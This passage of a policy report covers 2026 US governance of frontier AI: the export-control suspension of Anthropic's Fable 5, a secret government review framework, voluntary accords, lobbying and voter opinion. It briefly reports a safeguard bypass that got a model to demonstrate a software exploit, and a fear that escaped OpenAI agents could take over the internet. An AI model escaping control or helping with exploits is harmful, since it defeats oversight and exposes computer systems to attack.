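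Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could use one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried on the same task, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that no developer could release anything if a finding like this justified a recall, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that users can never get around. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

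The benefit of withdrawing a model depends on how much help attackers could get from other models. If a bypass creates a 1% chance of a cyberattack that would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion, so withdrawal is worthwhile if the outage costs less than that. But if attackers could get nine-tenths of the same help from models still on sale, withdrawal prevents only $100 million of the expected loss. A government that ignores the alternatives will overestimate what withdrawal achieves. It could fairly respond that a method that unlocks a small ability may also unlock larger ones, and that nobody can know until someone tests it.

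Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on an assessment of the risks and not on a phone call, referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He also said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, the department's testing office (S&P Global 2026). The public has not seen that assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the original safeguards, the case for an emergency looks weak, though they may have reached this view only after two weeks of work.

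Another possible explanation is a grudge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to foreign threats, according to MeriTalk. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models of similar ability. But CNN reports that Trump said in June he no longer saw Anthropic as a threat, and his officials were then drafting the new review framework with the company. The evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic would have received the letter if it had been on better terms with the Pentagon.

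### Is access to a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It usually does this by publishing a list of controlled items. When the department wants to act at once, it can impose the requirement on a single company through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice it has long used to restrict chip sales to China. Kessler told the House that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

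A licence requirement can also apply inside the United States, because the rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's home country. The letter to Anthropic combined this idea with two provisions. One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

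If an accountant in Toronto asks Fable to check a spreadsheet, the letter lawfully applies only if the model is controlled technology and answering the accountant counts as exporting it. Both ideas were new. Mayer Brown's lawyers write in a Mondaq briefing that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the software, and the accountant never receives the model.

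Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises further difficulties. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Its deemed-export rules also exclude compiled code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The military intelligence rule covers only certain countries, not including Canada. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

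The government has some arguments too. Remote access can transfer some of the technology, because a rival can distil a model by training its own on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that an answer that helps someone develop a controlled hacking tool could count as technology under the rules. That might justify controls on certain answers, but the letter covered every answer, including the accountant's. He considers the legal authority plausible but uncertain.

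The letter was easier to justify for Anthropic's own foreign staff, because an engineer who can open the file containing the model's weights has the technology itself. But these employees were probably among the people best able to repair the safeguards, and the letter kept them away from the models for two weeks.

No court ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its powers, then dropped its case once access returned. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the government is not neutral. Congress exempted export decisions from the ordinary law on court review of government agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department broke the statute or the Constitution.

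The administration had earlier rejected a tidier method. A Biden rule of January 2025 would have put the weights of some advanced models on the published control list. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, with no published rule on models, officials had to extend an old one to cover them. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to any use of export controls on software because inspectors can trace physical goods by serial number but have no similar way to trace a model.

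### What Anthropic gave in return

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

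Anthropic also trained another filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised to give officials early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for government research. These promises go further than California's law, which gives the state no access to models. The federal government had failed for years to legislate, but it obtained them from Anthropic in 18 days.

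Anthropic concluded that governments and companies need a common way to judge a bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would have scored very low on the first measure. The department had no such scale when it acted, so neither side could point to an agreed level of danger that would justify a recall.

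### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready. It showed the model to the government before launch, and officials asked it to start with a limited group of customers. The request followed concerns from two White House offices, and the administration approved customers one by one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. About 20 organisations got access at first (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). The government did not publish its criteria for choosing them.

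OpenAI complied but disliked the arrangement. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was better at finding software flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

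On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public release, and OpenAI released the model two days later, 13 days after the preview. But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

The official was legally right, since no statute or order compelled OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just watched its closest rival lose two models overnight. The law firm HSF Kramer asks in its briefing *License to model* (2026) how voluntary a review can be after that. At the July hearing, Kessler came close to answering when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

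### The secret review framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the regular process that OpenAI wanted. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Companies can ask whether a model they are developing is covered, and can help choose the "trusted partners" who get it after the government's review. The 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August, and on Monday a White House official told CNN that the framework was complete. That was very fast for work involving several departments and an intelligence agency.

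The White House decided not to publish its AI framework. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, which left smaller laboratories unsure whether the rules covered them (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

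Part of the content leaked anyway. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but "state-of-the-art" is not clearly defined. Leaving out open models is a large gap if the purpose is to find dangerous abilities before the public gets them, because an open model cannot be recalled once it is released. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA, but American companies that release open models also escape review.

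Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable. Her paper *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) objects to the secrecy and shows that security does not require it. For decades, the government has published technical limits in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to their products, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes a similar public trigger for AI. She would also set a maximum length for each review, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

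De Mooy reports that soon after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)), but it remained secret. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The process may well work, but outsiders cannot tell because they do not know what the government tests for or whether it has ever asked a company to change a model.

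### The White House accord

The summer's hacking incidents had increased the pressure for rules by September. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the first incident, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it too, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement.

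On paper, the accord matches much of what state legislators had struggled to pass. It calls for outside audits at once, while Illinois will not require them until 2028. But it places no legal duty on the companies and gives no official the power to punish one that breaks it. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense over time to turn the measures into law.

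The accord also had no deadlines at first. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set some, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim for their board committees to have met by the January deadline. A government task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time.

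Biden had made a similar bargain in July 2023, when leading companies promised to test their models and share information about risks. Shortly after Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep those promises (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The promises had some effect. MIT Technology Review had found progress on adversarial testing and cybersecurity, but much less on reporting models' abilities to the public.

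A voluntary accord between competitors also carries a legal risk that a statute could remove. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Three years before the letter to Anthropic, a European regulator took a leading AI product offline almost as quickly. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its president issued the order under an urgent procedure, without waiting for the full board. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day.

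The order rested on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018 and lets national authorities stop a company from processing personal data. The authority said at the start that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for training on so much of it, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children out. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and could appeal to a court. In April the authority listed the changes that would end the suspension.

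ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, and an age confirmation step for Italian users. These changes were modest and didn't require OpenAI to retrain the model or alter its abilities. During the ban, determined users could reach the service through a virtual private network, which hides their location. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

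Italy's order led European data protection authorities to set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within two weeks. The Italian authority used the same power again in January 2025, when it blocked DeepSeek's app two days after asking the company how it handled personal data.

Unlike the United States, Italy had no AI developer comparable in size to OpenAI to protect, and it had no power over OpenAI's staff or servers. It could threaten only the company's business in Europe, and its order covered only people in Italy.

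### Speed and quality

All these governments acted within days or months, while the EU took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing it against frontier developers. The table compares the quality of their actions on five points: whether companies could read the criteria in advance, whether similar companies got the same treatment, whether a company could appeal, what technical grounds supported the action, and what lasted.

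| Action | Speed | Published criteria | Equal treatment | Right of appeal | Technical grounds | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | 3 months from order to first reports | Yes, 10^26 operations | Yes, for every company above the threshold | None in the order | Compute as a rough guide to risk | Ended after 15 months; states copied the threshold |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | 3 days after release | No | No, one company | None in the letter | Disputed; assessment unpublished | Controls ended after 18 days; Anthropic's promises remain |
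| GPT-5.6 staged release, June 2026 | Before public release | No | Unclear | None, since formally voluntary | Government tests, unpublished | Ended after 13 days |
| Review framework, August 2026 | About 60 days | No | Closed models only | None known | Classified tests | In use by September |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure | General aims only | Six signatories | Not needed, since nothing is compulsory | Left to companies and auditors | First deadlines at the end of December |
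| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | 10 days after the leak | Yes, in EU law | Mostly; it also blocked other chatbots | Yes, to a court | A known data leak, but mainly legal grounds | Privacy changes; the power used again |

The Italian case shows that published criteria and a right of appeal need not slow a government down. Italy took only ten days because the EU had already spent six years proposing, negotiating and preparing for its data protection law. The Commerce Department also relied on an existing law, the 2018 statute, but Congress had written it to control what leaves the country. That law suited concerns about foreign spies reasonably well but was a poor fit for concerns about faulty safeguards, since American criminals can misuse a model too.

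This gives the LessWrong reader's argument mixed support. An administration that had spent a year and a half removing rules on AI stopped the sale of a leading model three days after its release, without a new law or a vote. That is about as fast as China's crackdown on tutoring. But the decision covered only one company, and the department set no rule for others to follow. Officials took another two months to write a general framework, which is voluntary.

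A government can act against a dangerous model first and hold the hearing afterwards, as the pending FRONTIER Act would require. That leaves room for an appeal even when the government has only hours to act, such as when a model is about to help someone attack a power grid. Procedure also affects how much companies tell the government. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a partner's model, and within days that partner had lost its product worldwide. A company that expects the same response to every report has a reason to keep the next weakness quiet, unless it knows which findings will lead to a recall.

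Members of both parties raised related doubts at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy in private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The bureau wanted $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more. Kessler told Self that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

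The executive can also undo its own actions quickly. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with one signature, and his successor could do the same to the framework of August 2026. If that happened, most people outside the participating companies would not know what protection they had lost, because the government has never told them what the framework contains.

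## Whether industry money or voters decide the outcome

The White House acted on frontier AI several times in 2026, but Congress passed no law on it. Critics of the industry often blame money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, argues in the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that only the opponents of regulation have money behind them. If he is right, we would expect opponents to have far outspent supporters and mostly got their way.

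### Spending on lobbying

Companies must regularly report what they spend on lobbying the US federal government. Frontier developers were late to start lobbying. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

The table shows how fast the totals grew. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* gives the 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2024 figures follow from their growth rates. The 2026 figures for both companies are the sum of the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and the third-quarter filings in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which also covers Nvidia.

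| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Anthropic | About $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $5.6 million |
| OpenAI | About $1.8 million | Nearly $3 million | $3.8 million |

Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026. More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of those registered in Washington, worked on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. But companies like Meta also lobby on many other subjects, and most AI lobbying has nothing to do with frontier models.

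These sums are tiny for the frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $9.4 million in nine months, which is less than their combined revenue for one hour at the rate they had reached by August.

The lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but not which side it took, so the spending totals cannot show how much money went into stopping regulation. Anthropic's filings included export controls on chips and the AI provisions of a children's online safety bill. OpenAI's included safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

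More lobbying also does not seem to go with less regulation. These companies' lobbying spending grew several-fold after 2024, and three states passed laws on frontier developers in the same period. Companies probably lobby hardest when they expect rules.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Much larger sums went into the November 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, which can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. The biggest AI network, Leading the Future, wants one light set of federal rules instead of state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who are among the largest investors in AI companies.

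Its rival, Public First, backs candidates who want stricter regulation. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded it (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). By September 2026 its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, so the AI industry paid for much of the campaign on both sides.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
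| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

The results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit ran the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. On these figures, supporters of regulation spent more, so Steinhauser's remark does not hold for the super PACs. Other industry money leaned toward opponents of regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, though donors who give that much usually care about more than AI.

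Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, according to The Intercept's analysis of official filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Money given to a candidate who will win anyway might get the donor a hearing later, but it does not change who sits in Congress. The filings may also be incomplete. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

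The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost it after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. The side with nearly twice as much money lost, so something other than money probably mattered, and the defeat is weak evidence that the industry can punish a legislator for regulating it. The race could still frighten other legislators, who will remember the attack on Bores more easily than how much each side spent.

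Candidates backed by industry money did badly in November. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

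Candidates who accepted help did not always adopt the donors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules.

### Six decisions

Election results are an indirect test of the industry's influence, because the industry cares more about laws than about who wins seats. The table shows whether the main industry groups got what they wanted in each of six decisions.

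| Decision | What they wanted | What happened | Result for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 1047, September 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted to stop it | The governor vetoed it | Won |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Large technology companies wanted the ban | The Senate removed it | Lost |
| California's Senate Bill 53, September 2025 | Several trade groups opposed it | It became law, with far lighter duties than the 2024 bill | Split |
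| Sale of H200 chips to China, December 2025 | Nvidia wanted permission | The administration agreed, but Nvidia later stopped the sales | Won at first |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Leading the Future wanted to stop it | It became law, and amendments then removed its ban on unsafe releases | Split |
| Later attempts to override state laws, November 2025 to December 2026 | Leading the Future and CCIA wanted Congress to pass one | Congress had not done so | Lost so far |

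The industry won twice, lost twice and got part of what it wanted twice. Minkin's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* describes record lobbying while Congress considered the ten-year ban, so the industry did not lose for lack of effort. Both losses were on proposals that needed Congress to pass a new law. Both wins came from a single official, a governor in one case and the president in the other. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months and had a close relationship with Trump, which may have mattered more than the company's $6 million budget.

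The "split" results show influence that a count of passed and failed bills would miss. A company that cannot block a bill can still get its strictest duty removed, and the law then counts as a victory for regulation. Companies can also have influence earlier, when a legislator drops a clause or a whole bill because a fight looks too expensive, and no tally can include those cases.

The score also treats the industry as having one view. Anthropic publicly opposed the ten-year ban and endorsed Senate Bill 53, so it won on both. Nvidia's victory on chips was a defeat for Anthropic, which had argued for tight export controls. With only six cases, the score depends on which ones are included. The industry would have another loss if the score included the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, and probably another win if it included the voluntary White House accord.

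Even where a company got its way, lobbying may not be the reason. Governor Newsom had his own doubts about a law based on the size of models, and the Trump administration could have favoured chip sales for trade reasons. The tally does rule out the simplest claim, that AI companies get whatever law they pay for. It better fits a weaker claim, that they are good at delaying and weakening laws but poor at getting them passed.

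### What companies and their employees asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act around the same time. In that article, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with a qualifier, such as a threshold that none of its existing products reached.

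The following year, OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. The bill applied only above a threshold and required no licence, so it was less demanding than what Altman had proposed. A company can sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but that preference places no burden on it while Congress passes no rule. OpenAI later helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, which suggests it accepts disclosure duties more readily than broad legal responsibility for harm.

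Anthropic's record is more consistent, though it has also softened laws. It asked for changes to Senate Bill 1047 before giving it qualified support, and now favours a federal power to block unsafe releases. Meta has been the firmest opponent. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Meta set up its own super PACs, one of which promised tens of millions of dollars for state candidates friendly to AI.

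Employees have often asked for stronger regulation than their employers have. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for protection for people who raise safety concerns in public, and a year later California included whistleblower protections in Senate Bill 53. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign Senate Bill 1047, which three of those companies opposed. The 2026 petition for an international framework had more than ten times as many signatures.

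None of these letters was binding, but frontier developers depend on a small number of researchers who could easily work elsewhere, which gives staff some power. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to Brockman's support for Leading the Future that he dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, nearly seven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year.

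### What voters want and how much they care

Most Americans want AI regulated, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Gold quotes a Gallup question that mentions slower development as a possible downside of safety rules. Fox News made voters choose between caution and speed (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), then asked about urgency (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll that asked only about pace.

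Figures for AI are much lower when polls ask people to weigh it against other issues, as in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

| Date and pollster | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Gallup | Should the government maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
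| December 2025, Fox News | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| May 2026, Fox News | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| September 2026, AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
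| October 2026, Pew | How important is AI to your vote? | 44% very important, 11th of 16 issues |
| October 2026, AP-NORC | Should new laws on AI be among the next Congress's highest priorities? | About 40% yes, against about 80% for the cost of living |

Voters were cautious about AI well before the state laws, so public caution alone cannot explain why the laws passed when they did. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Poll questions about slowing AI differ too much to measure a trend, but worry has grown. In Fox's December 2025 poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

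A legislator has more to fear from a few voters who would switch sides over an issue than from many who only have an opinion on it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district and 240,000 of them favour AI rules. If 2% of those supporters would change their vote because of AI, that is 4,800 people, enough to decide a close race but not a safe seat.

Voters also give little guidance on what the rules should be. In the December poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In September, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* found that 63% doubted the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. A politician can vote against almost any bill and still claim to share the public's concern.

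### What the midterms showed

In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, which suggests that the issue had become much more important by November. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% said crucial and 33% said major. They describe the question as being about data centres alone, whereas Crowell & Moring describe it as covering both AI and data centres.

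The figure is less impressive beside those for other issues, since a voter can name any number of major factors. In another survey, the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people, about nine in ten voters called the cost of living crucial or major, and about a quarter called AI crucial (Boston 25 News, *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt*). Prices had risen 3.7% in a year, and the war with Iran had pushed up energy costs. Democrats would probably have done well without AI as an issue, so their victory is weak evidence of a mandate to regulate it.

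Individual races offer somewhat better evidence. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI act, made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign for a House seat and won. Scott Wiener also won, while Bores lost. Two of the three best-known legislators behind state AI laws therefore won, but in a very good year for Democrats.

### Data centres and frontier models

Voters were clearest in opposing data centres. In thirteen states, they passed 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*. Eleven towns and cities in Ohio banned them. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown attacked the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, as "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him, although a cryptocurrency super PAC had spent $55 million to stop Brown.

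People who oppose a data centre are not necessarily asking for safety rules on AI models. When survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre.

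CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few want to stop AI development completely.

Banning data centres is also a different remedy from regulating AI models. Residents of Edgewater, Florida, where 77% voted for a ban, will be spared a data centre's noise and demand for water, but they remain as exposed as anyone else to a dangerous model trained in another state. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or pauses even before the elections. If enough places refused data centres, developers would have less computing power and frontier AI might advance more slowly. But companies can build elsewhere, including abroad, and a shortage of computing power would not make them test a model before releasing it.

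Voters can often act more directly on opposition to a local data centre than on concern about frontier models. A town can ban a data centre by referendum, while a federal safety law has to pass both chambers and probably get the president's signature. Congress also responds faster to complaints about electricity bills. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect customers from the energy costs of data centres, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a vote.

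Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending from now on. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, answered after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which Democrats will not have on their own.

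## Whether one country's regulator would be enough

Even if 60 senators did agree and the United States had a strict law on frontier models, American regulators could not inspect DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou. Some people who want AI regulated therefore think that even a determined government with no obstacles at home could not do enough alone.

A country's rules stop at its borders, so foreign rivals carry on. Companies can move somewhere friendlier, and a model can move more easily than a company because it is a file. Barnett writes that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so sustained restraint of almost any kind implies that countries must be able to verify that others are holding back too. He makes an exception for rules that rely mainly on lawsuits or on companies reporting their safety results. The exception is important because a duty to publish a safety plan takes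 a developer some paperwork and gives a foreign rival almost nothing, whereas a one-year halt in training gives the rival a year to gain ground.

The opposing argument, that one country's regulator would be enough, is mostly about the United States. Its government has authority over the five developers with the most computing power, and one rule would bind all five on the same day. OpenAI would not lose customers to Anthropic by waiting 90 days if Anthropic had to wait too. The Commerce Department's order in June also took two models away from customers in every country. President Trump, arguing in September that no new rules were needed, wrote that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* (2026).

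### What the heads of the laboratories said in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI now helps build its successors, and that developers should slow down so safety work can keep up. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the group of agents that escaped at OpenAI could take over the whole internet.

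His plan gets harder as more parties have to agree. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which it could do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though such an agreement might break competition law unless the government helped. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

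Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported him within days. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others, and the same is true of countries. Employees had made the same point in their July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but the signatories did not all agree on a remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) quotes a Google employee who signed although he thought deliberate slowing could do more harm than good.

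AI companies showed in 2026 that they can slow down a little on their own. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026). Altman said that the work did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company dropped out of the lead. But six weeks is a small part of the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, and no company has offered to wait that long while its rivals continue.

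The US government alone could solve the problem of competition between American companies by ordering them all to slow down or letting them agree to do so. However, *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei concedes that the need to keep ahead of China limits how far democracies can go. Trump's answer was that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

### Market access and the European Union

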